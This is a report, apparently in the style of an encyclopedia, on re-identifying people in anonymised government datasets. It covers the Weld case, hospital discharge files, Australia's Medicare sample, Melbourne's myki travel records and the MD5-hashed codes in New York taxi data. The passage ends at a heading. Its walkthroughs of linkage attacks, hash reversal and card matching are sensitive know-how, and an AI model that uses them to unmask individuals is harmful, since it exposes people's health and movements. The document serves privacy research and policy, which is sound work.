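# Re-identification risk in anonymised open government data: technical evidence, legal standards and release to AI developers

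## What governments publish and what "anonymised" means

Open government data is information that public bodies collect and put online for anyone to download and reuse. Much of it concerns things like budgets and bus stops, but some describes people, such as hospital patients or tram passengers. Before an agency publishes data about people, it removes names and other obvious identifiers and often makes some of the remaining details less precise. Europeans usually call the result anonymised, while Americans and Australians tend to call it de-identified.

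Whether data is anonymous matters because the law treats anonymous data as free to use, and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, does not apply to it. But researchers have repeatedly traced supposedly anonymous records back to the people they describe.

The World Bank's *Open Data Essentials* defines data as legally open if it is in the public domain or comes with few conditions on its use, and as technically open if it is on a public server in a machine-readable format, with no password or firewall. Governments, civil society groups and other experts wrote the Open Data Charter's *ODC Principles* in 2015. Under these principles, governments should publish data by default instead of waiting for citizens to ask, and anyone may use and redistribute open data. That includes cancer researchers, suspicious spouses and companies that train AI models.

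Open publication also means that the publisher cannot take the data back. *De-Identifying Government Datasets* (Garfinkel, Near and colleagues, 2023), a guide for US agencies from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that recalling a release is difficult if not impossible. In one Australian case, the federal Department of Health posted the medical bills of a tenth of the population online on 1 August 2016. It removed the file on 8 September, the day it learned of a weakness in the data, but by then people had downloaded the file about 1,500 times, according to the federal privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC, 2018).

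The other case began in July 2018, when Victoria's public transport agency gave three years of travel records to the organisers of a data science contest in Melbourne, who told contestants they could do what they liked with the data. Two days after the contest closed, one contestant posted a full copy on a blog, where it stayed until January 2019. The contestant removed it only after inquiries from the state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC). In *Disclosure of myki travel information* (2019), OVIC thought it reasonable to assume that other contestants still had copies.

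An agency that publishes a file about people has to consider whether they could be re-identified using information available at the time or released later, including the agency's own future releases.

### Four kinds of release

Microdata is data with one record per person, or per event such as a hospital stay. For example, each row in New York State's hospital discharge files describes one discharge, with the patient's characteristics, diagnosis, treatment and charges. According to the catalogue entry in Open Data Network's *Hospital Inpatient Discharges (SPARCS De-Identified): 2015*, the state removed the fields it considered identifying and cut the day and month from dates. Open Data Network's *Hospital Inpatient Discharges (SPARCS De-Identified): 2017* lists the fields in the 2017 version, which gives ages in five bands (30 to 49, for example) and only the first three digits of the zip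 code. In records that concern an abortion, a redaction notice replaces the hospital's name.

A history links one person's records over time, with a code in place of the name. The Australian medical bills are an example. According to OAIC, the file covered about 2.5 million people and had about 3 billion lines. For each patient, it gave a code, the sex, the year of birth and one of four broad regions. It also listed almost every service the patient had claimed from Medicare, the public health insurer, between 1984 and 2014, and almost every subsidised prescription from 2003 on, each with an item number and a date. The department had shifted the dates by up to 14 days, but it used the same shift for all of a patient's records, which preserved the intervals between appointments. Medical researchers want those intervals, but they are also a large part of what makes one patient's history different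 from everybody else's.

Statistical tables report counts, totals or averages for groups. The Australian government also published a table from Medicare's bills, showing how often each item appeared by month, state, sex and ten-year age band. The table does not show which bills belong to the same patient. Vanessa Teague, Chris Culnane and Benjamin Rubinstein of the University of Melbourne compare the two releases in detail in *The Limitations of De-Identification*, a guide they wrote for the regulator OVIC. They consider the table fairly harmless, although 27 percent of its entries are unique.

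In free text, such as court judgments, inspection reports and press notices, identifying details sit inside sentences, so there is no column to delete. The Court of Justice of the European Union titled one of its judgments *OC v Commission*, using two letters in place of the applicant's name. OC's complaint concerned a press release. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, recounts the Court's reasoning. Press releases go to journalists, including investigative ones, so the Court had to consider what an investigative journalist could work out.

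As a rule of thumb, the EDPB expects identification to be easiest where a release has separate records for individuals, many facts in each record and fine detail in each fact. By that standard, histories carry the highest risk of the four and tables of averages the lowest, though a table can still reveal a lot if its groups are small or if someone can combine it with other tables.

### Identifiers, codes and what an attacker knows

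To illustrate the vocabulary, suppose a hospital publishes the table below after deleting the columns for names and health insurance numbers. Each stay belongs to a different patient.

| Stay | Birth date | Sex | Postcode | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 March 1951 | F | 9041 | Hip fracture |
| 2 | 2 September 1958 | F | 9044 | Pneumonia |
| 3 | 14 March 1951 | M | 9041 | Heart attack |
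| 4 | 27 June 1955 | M | 9048 | Type 2 diabetes |
| 5 | 9 January 1984 | F | 9044 | Depression |
| 6 | 30 November 1984 | F | 9044 | Depression |
| 7 | 21 May 1987 | M | 9041 | Appendicitis |
| 8 | 5 August 1983 | M | 9048 | Kidney stones |

The deleted columns held direct identifiers, which are values that identify a person by themselves. Birth date, sex and postcode are quasi-identifiers, which don't identify anyone alone but can in combination. Four of the patients are women and four are men, every postcode covers at least two stays, and two patients have the same birthday, but no two rows match on all three columns.

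To put a name to a unique record, an attacker needs auxiliary data, which is information about the person that the attacker already knows or can find outside the table. It may come from a newspaper, a social media profile or personal acquaintance. Banks, insurers and employers hold a great deal of it. Academics and journalists carry out most of the re-identifications that become public, and the Melbourne researchers point out that a determined attacker would have at least as much information as law-abiding people like themselves can find.

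Which columns are quasi-identifiers also depends on the auxiliary data available. In the invented table, diagnosis is sensitive, but it can also identify a patient. A neighbour who watched an ambulance crew carry a woman with a broken hip out of her house can use the diagnosis to find stay 1, then read off her date of birth. Australia's Department of Health misjudged this risk when it released medical bills, because it did not expect outsiders to know when a patient had surgery. It had reduced the demographic details until they could not identify anyone by themselves, but the Melbourne researchers showed that a year of birth combined with the rough date of an operation could. Garfinkel and colleagues conclude that all information is potentially identifying.

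Pseudonymisation means replacing names or numbers with codes while keeping each person's records linked. Researchers need the link to follow a patient from one treatment to the next. Victoria's transport agency pseudonymised the records of its travel card, myki, by replacing each card's number with a new, meaningless one. The agency maintained that this had "anonymised the individuals". But all the trips made with one card over three years carried the same new number, with stops and with times to the second, so anyone who could recognise a couple of the trips could find the rest. Victoria's deputy privacy commissioner found that it was reasonably possible to identify a substantial proportion of the passengers. Garfinkel and colleagues note that codes of this kind frequently raise the risk of re-identification, even when the key that turns them back into names is kept secure.

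Anonymisation is processing by which a publisher tries to make the people in a dataset unidentifiable, and anonymised data is the result, whether or not the attempt worked. The literature uses such terms inconsistently. The Melbourne researchers complain that officials often confuse two meanings of "de-identify", which can refer to a procedure, such as deleting names and widening age ranges, or to a state in which nobody can reasonably identify the individuals. The procedure is easy to carry out, but the state is hard to reach, and a conscientious official may complete the procedure without reaching it. The EDPB applies "anonymisation" only to processing that succeeds.

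Garfinkel and colleagues go furthest and advise against using the word "anonymised" at all. Their example is a file of medical test results from which a clinic has deleted names and patient numbers but kept the room and time of each appointment. Anyone who finds a second list with rooms, times and names could identify the patients through linkage, the matching of a record in one dataset to the same person's record in another. Since a publisher can never be sure that no such list exists, Garfinkel and colleagues prefer a term that implies less protection.

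### Three harms

Re-identification in the strict sense means finding out which person a record describes. Suppose Tom's colleague knows that Tom was born on 27 June 1955, lives in postcode 9048 and was in this hospital during the months the table covers. Only stay 4 fits, so the colleague has found Tom's record and learned that he has diabetes.

Finding a person's record usually reveals something new about them, but not always. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, had a heart valve replaced in Brisbane in August 2011, and the press reported it. The government's table of Medicare counts shows exactly one such operation that month for a man aged 45 to 54 in Queensland, so the entry is his. The Melbourne researchers learned nothing new from the match because the details in the entry (his sex, age band, state and operation) were already public.

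Someone can also learn a fact about a person without finding their record. Suppose an acquaintance of Anna's knows that she was born in 1984, lives in postcode 9044 and was in the hospital. Stays 5 and 6 both fit, and the table doesn't show which is hers. But both patients had depression, so the acquaintance now knows Anna's diagnosis. Statisticians call this attribute disclosure, to distinguish it from identity disclosure, which is what happened to Tom. A publisher who checks only whether each person is hidden among others will miss attribute disclosure.

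Not every new conclusion about a person counts as a disclosure. If a bank learns from old loan records that borrowers with certain characteristics often default, it may well turn down a new applicant who has them. The records contain nothing about that applicant, and the EDPB does not count this kind of inference against the dataset. Garfinkel and colleagues take a similar view, holding that confidentiality is breached when the use of a person's own data improves a guess about that person. Without a distinction like this, every useful statistic would count as a disclosure, because statistics are published to let people learn about groups, and learning about a group supports conclusions about its members.

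Learning that someone is in a dataset, which the technical literature calls membership inference, can be enough to reveal something about them. The EDPB gives the mild example of a dataset drawn from a rowing club, where working out that Alex is in the data shows that Alex belongs to the club. If the eight stays had been at an addiction clinic, the same discovery would be much more harmful, and deleting the diagnosis column would not prevent it.

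Whether the target is in the file also affects how far an attacker can trust a match. The Australian medical bills covered one person in ten, so a single history that fits the target may belong to a similar person who was sampled when the target was not. More auxiliary data can sometimes show whether the target is in the file. The Melbourne researchers looked for Rudd's operation in the 10 percent sample, found none for a man of his age in the right state, and concluded that he was not in it. He had a one in ten chance of being selected. If he had been, the newspaper report that matched him to a harmless line in the table of counts would have led to thirty years of his medical bills.

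## Identifying people from birth date, sex and postcode

The simplest linkage attack compares anonymised records with a list of named people. On the eight hospital stays above, it works like this.

The attacker starts by choosing columns that the hospital's table shares with a list of named people. Latanya Sweeney, the computer scientist who made this attack famous, points out that voter lists, city directories and motor vehicle records often give postcodes and birth dates alongside names. So birth date, sex and postcode serve as the quasi-identifiers, and the attacker hopes to learn the diagnosis.

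Next, the attacker looks for combinations of the three values that occur only once. In this table all eight do. The last step is to look up each combination in the named list. Suppose the electoral roll for the three postcodes has several thousand entries, including these:

| Name | Birth date | Sex | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 27 June 1955 | M | 9048 |
| Anna | 30 November 1984 | F | 9044 |
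| Ruth | 2 September 1958 | F | 9044 |
| Clara | 2 September 1958 | F | 9044 |
| Paul | 21 May 1987 | M | 9041 |

Only Tom fits stay 4. Anna's acquaintance, who knew just her year of birth, couldn't choose between stays 5 and 6, but the full birth date on the roll points to stay 6. Ruth and Clara both fit stay 2, so the attacker learns that one of them may have had pneumonia, but not which. Nobody on the roll fits stay 8, perhaps because the patient is a foreign citizen and can't vote.

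Paul is harder to identify with certainty than Tom, even though he is the only person on the roll who matches stay 7. Another man born on the same day may live in 9041 without being registered to vote, and he may have been the one with appendicitis. The attacker would then attribute a stranger's illness to Paul, and neither list would reveal the mistake. To be certain, the attacker has to know that no other resident of 9041, registered or not, shares Paul's birth date and sex.

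### How many people are unique

The chance that someone is unique depends on how many people live in the area and how many combinations of values they could have. Suppose an area has n residents, each equally likely to have any of N combinations. The probability that a given neighbour has a different combination from a particular resident is 1 − 1/N. The probability that all n − 1 neighbours do is (1 − 1/N)^(n−1), which is very close to e^(−(n−1)/N) when N is large. The same reasoning applies to every resident, so this is also the expected share of residents who are unique.

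A postcode area of 10,000 people has 58,400 possible combinations of birth date and sex (365 birthdays × 80 birth years × 2 sexes). Under the formula, 84 percent of residents are expected to be unique, and another 14 percent to share their combination with just one other person. If the hospital publishes only the year of birth, 160 combinations remain, with an average of 62 or 63 people each, and the expected share of unique residents is effectively zero. The share falls so steeply because N is in the exponent.

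Real ages are uneven, which can raise or lower the share of people who are unique. Suppose that half of the 10,000 residents are students aged 18 to 22. The students have only 3,650 possible combinations of birth date and sex, so about 25 percent of them are unique. The other 5,000 residents are spread over 75 birth years, and 91 percent of them are unique. Overall, 58 percent of residents are unique, compared with 84 percent if ages were evenly spread. When only the year of birth is given, uneven ages can instead make some people unique. Each combination of birth year and sex may average more than 60 people, but a real postcode can easily have just one man aged 97.

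### Estimates for the United States

*Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) estimated from the 1990 census that 87 percent of Americans (216 million of 248 million) were likely to be unique on five-digit ZIP code, sex and full date of birth. *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) repeated the exercise on the 2000 census and got 63 percent. Golle had counts of men and women by single year of age for each ZIP code and assumed that birthdays fall evenly over the year, which amounts to applying the formula above to each age group separately.

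| Published with sex and ZIP code | Formula, 10,000 people, even ages | Sweeney, 1990 census | Golle, 2000 census |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full birth date | 84% | 87.1% | 63.3% |
| Month and year of birth | 0.5% | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| Year of birth | 0% | 0.04% | 0.2% |

Golle could not explain the gap between Sweeney's 87 percent and his 63 percent. His estimate for 1990 was 61 percent, so population change is not the reason. He suspected that the 1990 ZIP code data was too coarse, but Sweeney's counting rule probably matters more. She divided each ZIP code into eight age bands and compared the number of residents in each band with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex, which is 4,380 for ages 19 to 24. She counted all the residents of a band as likely to be unique if they did not outnumber the combinations, and none of them otherwise.

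This rule ignores the chance that people share a birth date, sex and ZIP code. When 4,380 people fall at random into 4,380 combinations, only about 37 percent are alone in theirs. The rule counts all 37,077 residents of ZIP code 10475 in New York as unique because no age band exceeded its limit, whereas the formula gives roughly half. In age bands over the limit, the rule counts nobody as unique, although a few people will be. This would explain why Sweeney's figures for the coarser birth dates are lower than Golle's. For full birth dates, 63 percent is the better estimate.

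Golle also found that the risk is lowest at around age 20, because students are concentrated in university towns, and rises rapidly after 50. A 21-year-old man in the ZIP code of Camp Pendleton, a Marine base in California, shared his sex, ZIP code and year of birth with 4,099 others.

People who are not unique may still have little protection from re-identification. Golle estimated that if a file gives sex, full birth date and county instead of ZIP code, only 15 percent of Americans are unique, but 44 percent are in a group of five or fewer people with the same details. An attacker who knows one more fact about the target, such as the month of an operation, can often narrow five candidates down to one.

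Sweeney acknowledges that an attacker still has to find unique people in a list that includes names. But she regards her estimates as a minimum because they cover only three fields, and hospital files have dozens.

### The dispute over Governor Weld

The best-known linkage attack took place in Massachusetts in 1997. The state's Group Insurance Commission, which buys health insurance for state employees, had collected data on about 135,000 employees and their relatives, with nearly a hundred fields for each medical encounter. Sweeney (2002) reports in *k-anonymity* that the commission believed the data was anonymous, so it gave a copy to researchers and sold one to industry. The records had no names but included birth dates, sex and five-digit ZIP codes.

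Sweeney, then a graduate student, set out to find William Weld, the governor at the time, in the medical data. She bought the voter list for Cambridge, where he lived, for $20 and received 54,805 names. Six voters had Weld's birth date. Three of them were men, and Weld was the only one in his ZIP code. Sweeney recalls in *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know* that his combination was also unique in the medical data, so she had his record. She got the idea from a mental calculation: 365 days, two sexes and 78 years of life make 56,940 combinations, while an average ZIP code had only about 25,000 people. The formula gives 64 percent for 56,940 combinations and 25,000 people, very close to Golle's result.

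The case shaped American health privacy rules and has been disputed ever since. In *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (2012), Daniel Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, argues that Weld was a special case and that the voter list proved much less than people think. He points out that Weld had collapsed on stage at a college graduation on 18 May 1996. Television stations replayed the footage, and newspapers reported his hospital, his tests, when he left and that he had influenza. Anyone with the insurance data could have found him from those facts without a voter list.

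Barth-Jones also argues that the voter list was incomplete. It covered only 55 percent of Cambridge's roughly 99,000 residents, leaving out children and around 35 percent of adults. An unregistered man with Weld's birth date could therefore have lived in the same ZIP code. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 there. With 365 possible birthdays, the formula gives a 62 percent chance that none of the others shared Weld's, and Barth-Jones concludes that the voter list match had at best a two-thirds chance of being right. The same ZIP code had roughly a thousand 20-year-old men, and each would have had only a 6 percent chance of being the only one with his birthday.

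Barth-Jones is right that the voter list was unnecessary in Weld's case, and that being unique on a list doesn't prove being unique in the population. But his 62 percent chance that no other man shared Weld's birthday is too low, because it counts all the other 50-year-old men as possible matches, when the voter list had already ruled out those who were registered. If 35 percent were unregistered, about 60 possible matches remain, and the chance that none of them shared Weld's birthday is about 85 percent. Even if one of them did, the record in the insurance data could still have been Weld's.

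Attackers do not always need certainty. Barth-Jones compares the chance of error with the thresholds scientists use for statistical significance, but an employer who wants to avoid hiring someone with a serious illness may act on a probable match. He concedes that companies selling very expensive drugs could tolerate many wrong matches, though he expects that contacting so many people would expose the companies. He also agrees that full birth dates together with five-digit ZIP codes put too many people at risk. He mainly objects to citing the Weld case as evidence about data released under the stricter rules that followed.

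Sweeney accuses critics including Barth-Jones of distorting the details of her experiments, but her later studies are a better answer to him. One concerns the Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers post genetic and medical profiles online without having to give their names. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2013) reports in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* that Sweeney's team looked at 1,130 profiles, of which about 579 gave ZIP code, sex and full birth date. The team put names to 241 of these, or 42 percent. Sweeney, Abu and Winn (2013), in *Identifying Participants in the Personal Genome Project by Name*, used voter lists and other public records, and found names in documents that volunteers had attached to their profiles. Of the names, 84 percent were correct, or 97 percent allowing for nicknames.

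The result supports Barth-Jones on one point and weakens the other. Gaps in public lists usually left the team unable to name a volunteer, as happened with 338 of the 579. Wrong names were much rarer than his estimate for Weld would suggest, although the attached documents may have helped the team avoid them.

### Matching hospital records to news stories

In her Washington State study, Sweeney tested whether publicity makes people other than governors identifiable. The state charged $50 for a file of virtually all its 2011 hospital stays. The file had 648,384 records with 88 fields each, including the hospital, five-digit ZIP code, age in years and months, month of discharge, length of stay and diagnoses. It had no names or full birth dates.

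Sweeney searched a newspaper archive for stories from that year about people who had gone to hospital. She found 66 stories, mostly about road accidents, which covered 81 people after she excluded patients treated in other states. She looked up their birth dates and ZIP codes in online public records and translated the stories into hospital diagnosis codes. A program then searched the file for each person. If no record fitted, it tried again without one or two of the details, and it accepted a match only when exactly one record was left.

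The program found a single matching record for 35 of the 81 people, or 43 percent. It found two or more for another 21 and none for the remaining 25. A reporter reached eight of the 35, and all eight confirmed that the record was theirs. This is good evidence for the method, though a few of the other 27 matches could be wrong. Ten of the 35 records mentioned conditions such as drug dependency or venereal disease, even though most of the patients had been in road accidents. Sweeney also gave five of the harder cases to a temporary worker with no technical training, who solved all five within two working days by searching the internet for more details. The state responded by restricting the full file to applicants who pass a review.

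The 43 percent figure applies only to people whose accidents made the news, so it can't be used to estimate how many of the 648,384 records an outsider could identify. The study partly supports Barth-Jones, because its identifications relied on news reports, as he thinks Weld's did. But most of these patients were not public figures. Employers, lenders and neighbours also know about hospital stays that no newspaper covers, and they could use Sweeney's method just as well.

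Even a name can be ambiguous, because many people share the same one. Carter and Stratton (2025), in *Investigating privacy risks in open government data*, had this problem when they looked for the home addresses of professional basketball players in a file from the US tax authority. The file has 1.39 million short returns from small nonprofit organisations, each with the name and address of an officer. It is not anonymised, but the matching problem is much the same as with hospital records.

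Of the returns, 5,769 had an officer with the same name as one of the 5,738 men who have played in the NBA. Carter and Stratton sorted these by how common the name was and checked them by hand, starting with the rarest. Confirmed matches became scarce as the names became more common, and they stopped after more than 100 returns in a row had produced none. In all, they checked 384 returns and confirmed 13 percent. About half of the confirmed returns gave a non-commercial address, probably the player's home.

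A player with a rare name was therefore much easier to find than one who shares his name with hundreds of other Americans. The returns don't include birth dates, and Carter and Stratton think this did a lot to protect people. With a birth date on each return, they could have checked even the most common names against the players' published birth dates in seconds.

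## Identifying people from medical billing and travel histories

People can remain identifiable in a dataset even after names, birth dates and postcodes are removed if each person's records share a code, as they did in Australia's medical billing data and Melbourne's travel data. A long history usually differs from everybody else's, even when every entry in it is common. Outsiders can also sometimes work out the original number that a code replaced.

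A combination of common events can identify a person because people who share one event rarely share the next. If a dataset covers a million people and an attacker knows several facts about one of them, each true of one person in a hundred, the first fact leaves about 10,000 other candidates, the second about 100, the third about 1, and the fourth probably none. This calculation assumes that the facts are unrelated. Two neighbours with the same employer may catch the same tram every morning, so knowing about ten of those trips helps tell them apart little more than knowing about one, whereas knowing about a single trip to a dentist across town helps much more.

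### Codes that outsiders can reverse

In 2014 New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission released records of more than 173 million taxi trips in response to a freedom of information request, and the requester put them online. Each record gave the trip's start and end times and locations, with separate codes for the cab and the driver that stayed the same from trip to trip.

The commission had made the codes with MD5, a hash function that turns any input into a string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same output, and there is no practical way to calculate the input from the output. But an attacker who can list every possible input can hash the whole list and look up each published code in the results.

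Vijay Pandurangan, a software engineer, noticed that one driver appeared to be doing an incredible amount of business. He recognised the driver's code as the MD5 hash of the digit 0, so he knew that those entries were errors and that New York's taxi commission had hashed its cab and licence numbers without adding anything secret. The numbers follow fixed patterns, such as a digit, a letter and two more digits for a cab. Pandurangan counted about 19 million possible cab numbers and 3 million possible licence numbers, and hashed all of them in under two minutes. Using about ten computers, he then replaced the codes throughout the files in less than an hour. Since public lists match licence numbers to names, anyone could now find out who drove each trip, add up a driver's income and guess where the driver lived.

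A better hash function would not have helped much, since one that ran ten thousand times more slowly would have delayed Pandurangan by only two weeks. He recommends either encrypting each number with a secret key, which an attacker would also have to guess, or giving each cab and driver a random number, from which the original number cannot be calculated, and using it throughout the data.

The records also exposed some passengers, though they did not mention them. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* recounts that press photographs of celebrities often show the cab's number, which was enough to track the celebrities in the data. Random codes would have prevented this, but they would not have stopped someone who saw a passenger get in at a known place and time from finding the trip. Neither Pandurangan nor Route Fifty's *How a Software Engineer Deanonymized Data on 173 Million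 NYC Taxi Trips* (2014) mentions a response from the city.

Australia's Department of Health made a similar mistake in 2016 when it encoded doctors' identities in its 10 percent sample of medical bills. Each bill for a medical service carried a provider code, which the department made with a pseudorandom number generator, a program that always produces the same random-looking digits from the same starting number, or seed. The department used the provider's real number as the seed, mixed part of that number into the result, and described the method in notes published with the data.

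Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017) recall in *Health Data in an Open World* that the description was enough for them to guess the algorithm and reverse it. They later learned that people on Twitter had discussed the weakness weeks earlier. According to OAIC's *Publication of MBS/PBS data* (2018), the method dated from the mid-1990s, and the government had used a version of it since 2005 for prescription data supplied to approved research organisations. The department thought it extremely unlikely that anyone with the necessary skills would use them on the provider numbers. That may have been reasonable when only a few approved organisations had the data, but it was a poor assumption for data available to anyone online.

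A provider's patients, pharmacists and insurers often know the provider number, so they could have looked up that provider's services and fees. The department had encoded patients' numbers in a similar way. The OAIC knew of nobody who had reversed that encoding, and only one government agency could have linked the decoded numbers to people.

### Patients in the Australian sample

The Melbourne researchers then tried to identify patients without breaking any encryption. Teague started by looking for herself among the 17,310 women in the sample who were born in the same year as her. Two of her children were born in Australia, in 2006 and 2011. Only 59 of the women had given birth in both years, 23 of them in Victoria, where she lives. No record matched the children's exact birth dates, even allowing for the department's two-week shift, so she concluded that she was not in the sample. If she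 had been, the sort of facts found on a typical Wikipedia page would have isolated her record.

Culnane and colleagues next wrote 43 queries about other people, mostly public figures, using Wikipedia and news stories about births, footballers' injuries and politicians' operations. Seven queries returned exactly one record, and the researchers estimate that three or four of these matches are correct. Since the sample covered a tenth of the population, it should have included about four of the 43 people, so the researchers probably found most of those who were in it.

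The other matches are likely to be strangers with similar histories. To check for this, the researchers used the government's table of Medicare counts, which covers everyone. For one operation, the table showed two more patients who could have had the same record, so the chance of a mistake was as high as two in three. In another search, they were fairly confident they had found a senator known to have had tuberculosis, because a man of the right age in the sample had been tested for it. But the table listed four such tests for his age group and state at the time, and the match proved false.

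The researchers think the same queries would have given them 30 or 40 very confident identifications if the department had published everyone's bills. Sampling protected the nine in ten Australians who were left out, but it did little for the rest, because a correct match is still correct when the attacker is unsure of it.

A company with its own records could identify patients on a much larger scale. Of the 2.1 million patients with bills in 2014, nearly 900,000 had a yearly total of Medicare benefits that was unique in the sample. A private health insurer could add up the claims it knows about, find its customers by their totals and read their bills from the decades before they joined, and it would have no reason to tell anyone.

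The researchers also tested whether larger date shifts would have protected mothers. They treated two women as indistinguishable if they were born in the same year and their corresponding deliveries were at most four weeks apart, because shifting dates by up to 14 days can put two events from the same day four weeks apart. By this rule, more than 55,000 women were unique. With shifts of up to 28 days, 30,000 were still unique, and with shifts of up to 90 days, more than 9,000 were.

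The 90-day shift protected about five in six of the mothers who had been unique, a bigger gain than Culnane and colleagues suggest when they say that larger shifts improved privacy only a little. But three months is a third of a pregnancy, and dates that far off would spoil many studies of childbirth. The test also underestimates the risk. The department's shifts preserved the interval between births, so an attacker who knew that interval could have told apart many women whom the researchers counted as indistinguishable.

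Shifting dates does almost nothing to protect people with the rarest records. In one group of older mothers, each had a unique combination of her own birth year and the year she had the child. The department could have deleted their records, but that would have biased research on late motherhood. The researchers also argue that there is no clear point at which to stop deleting, because everyone is unusual once enough is known about them.

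The government restricted linked medical bills to approved research organisations under contract, and in December 2016 it published a stricter procedure for releasing sensitive records. It had announced in September that it would make it a crime to re-identify published government data, with retroactive effect. Its bill contained no general exemption for researchers. Culnane and colleagues objected that the bill would discourage people from reporting weaknesses, while an insurer could evade it by linking the file to a coded copy of its own customer list. The bill did not become law. The OAIC later held that the data identified providers but not patients.

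### Passengers in the Melbourne travel data

Victoria's transport agency gave the data science contest a file recording 1.8 billion uses of 15.1 million travel cards. According to OVIC, the agency had concluded beforehand that an attacker trying to recognise a cardholder by their trips would need "basically a travel diary" and would struggle to tell similar cards apart.

*Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague, 2019) describes how the same three researchers needed far less information to identify two of their own cards in travel data. Two of them had registered their cards and could see their last six months of trips online, timed to the second. The time of one rush-hour trip by Rubinstein matched 48 cards, and the time of Culnane's first trip matched 59. In each case, adding a second trip left only the researcher's own card. They confirmed both results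 by checking when the cards were first used.

Once the researchers had found their own cards in the data, they could look for people who had travelled with them by searching for cards used at the same stop within five seconds. Culnane had once left an evening seminar with an acquaintance and boarded the same tram. Four cards matched. Two were ruled out because they were concession cards, and a third because it had been used for only a handful of trips, whereas the acquaintance commuted. The fourth was regularly used to travel to and from the station near his home, and he confirmed its expiry date. A former partner, or someone who went on a single date with the target, could identify the target's card in the same way and see up to three years of trips.

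The researchers could also identify a stranger. Anthony Carbines, a member of the state parliament who agreed to be named, often tweeted about his train journeys. The data showed each card's type, and members of parliament have their own. Only two of their cards had been used at the station near his office, one of them only once. The other matched all 18 tweets the researchers checked. Three of those tweets were enough to identify his card without the card type, because no other card matched them.

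To measure the risk for ordinary passengers, the researchers drew random trips from each card in one week of 2017 data and checked whether any other card had the same trips. They then repeated the test with less precise times.

| Precision of time | Trips known, with stop | Cards unique |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 1 | Close to 80% |
| Five minutes | 2 | Over 60% |
| Hour | 3 | Over 50% |
| Day | 3 | Almost 30% |

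Even with times rounded to the hour, someone who knew three trips made with a card would therefore have been able to single it out in most cases. These figures understate the risk for regular travellers, because many cards were used only once or twice that week.

The risk also depends on where a person travels. Data61, a government research body that analysed the file for OVIC, found that 62 percent of pairs of card uses on a typical day were unique when it knew the stops and the times to within ten minutes. For trips involving the five busiest stations in the city centre, the figure was about 10 percent. Data61's analysts also found their own cards using only the fact that they had visited the stops nearest five tourist attractions within 11 days. They thought that someone with Excel, a good understanding of the data and some spare time could do simple searches of this kind.

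The card codes also had a flaw, though a smaller one than New York's. OVIC found that the agency's algorithm was "not demonstrably reversible", but the numbers it produced had patterns. For example, the 180,000 highest all belonged to cards first used after 1 May 2018, so someone could tell from a code roughly when its owner got the card. Data61 found that 36 percent of first uses were unique by stop and ten-minute period, so the date of a new arrival's first tram ride could help identify their card.

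A contestant warned officials in September 2018 after finding a friend's trips in the data. The officials set up a response team, which saw no significant risk because identifying someone would require supplementary information. Every linkage attack requires such information, and OVIC did not accept the argument. It issued a compliance notice that required the transport department to document its data release procedures, set up a data governance programme and train its staff. At the start of the investigation, OVIC decided against recommending that passengers be told, because cardholders could still see some of the published trips in their online accounts and a warning might have taught people how to use them to identify others.

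Sydney's transport agency had published similar data in 2016 without exposing anyone's history. It released only the number of card uses at each place in each 15-minute period, with small random changes to the counts, and had the Melbourne researchers check the method first. Because the data contained only counts, analysts could not follow journeys, as many contestants in Melbourne would have wanted to do.

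### Larger datasets and less precise locations

In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four approximate places and times could single out about 95 percent of the mobile phone users in a dataset. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* presents this as a way to identify users with 95 percent accuracy, which overstates the finding because a user whose record is unique has not necessarily been identified.

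*The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* uses three months of location data to address the objection that people who are unique among a million phone users might not be unique in a whole population. The share of unique people falls as a dataset grows, but more and more slowly, so extending the slope measured near one million people in a straight line gives a minimum for larger datasets. By this estimate, at least 73 percent of people in a dataset of 20 million would be unique from four points, and at least 90 percent from five.

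In travel histories covering 60 million people, four points are enough to single out an estimated 93 percent of people. The guaranteed minimum is 22 percent with four points and 87 percent with five. The calculation assumes that people move independently, but couples and families do not, so it probably overstates how easily an attacker can tell members of one household apart.

Publishers sometimes hide where and when the recorded movements took place. Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025), in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, tested this protection on a public research dataset that followed 100,000 phone users in Japan for 75 days. The dataset gave positions on an unlabelled grid and numbered the days instead of dating them.

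They identified the city by comparing the density of users on the grid with population maps of Japan's ten largest cities, trying each rotation and mirror image. Nagoya matched almost perfectly. To find the dates, they used the daily rhythm of activity to separate working days from non-working days, then looked for weekdays when people had stayed off work. Between 2015 and 2024, only a period starting on 15 September 2019 had public holidays on all of those weekdays. With that start date, the quietest day in the data was the day Typhoon Hagibis struck Japan.

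With the real places and dates restored, one known place and half-hour singled out 13 percent of users, and two singled out 97 percent. The combination of home and workplace was unique for 68 percent. An earlier study cited in *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* reported that up to 35 percent of people could be identified from their two most visited phone towers. Mishra and colleagues did not try to name anyone. Because the users were a sample of the city's residents, a match would also be uncertain for the same reason as a match in the Australian bills.

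They then tried to protect the data by moving each recorded location at random. With a setting meant to hide people within a one-kilometre radius, Nagoya was still the best match, and repeated visits to the same place still revealed information about where people lived. Settings strong enough to protect people distorted the population distribution so badly that the data lost much of its value for analysis. *There goes Wally* (2018) likewise concludes that making times and places less precise is not enough to protect movement histories. Its results suggest that publishers should also delete events that single someone out and insert fake ones.

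## Reconstructing individual records from published statistics

Sydney's transport agency protected its passengers by publishing only counts, and statistical agencies have long relied on the same idea. The US Census Bureau's sample of individual records from the 2010 census identified no area with fewer than 100,000 residents, but its tables from the same census covered blocks with a single resident. The Bureau assumed that totals reveal less than records do, but an outsider with enough totals can sometimes work out the records behind them. Computer scientists call this reconstruction.

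### A block with three residents

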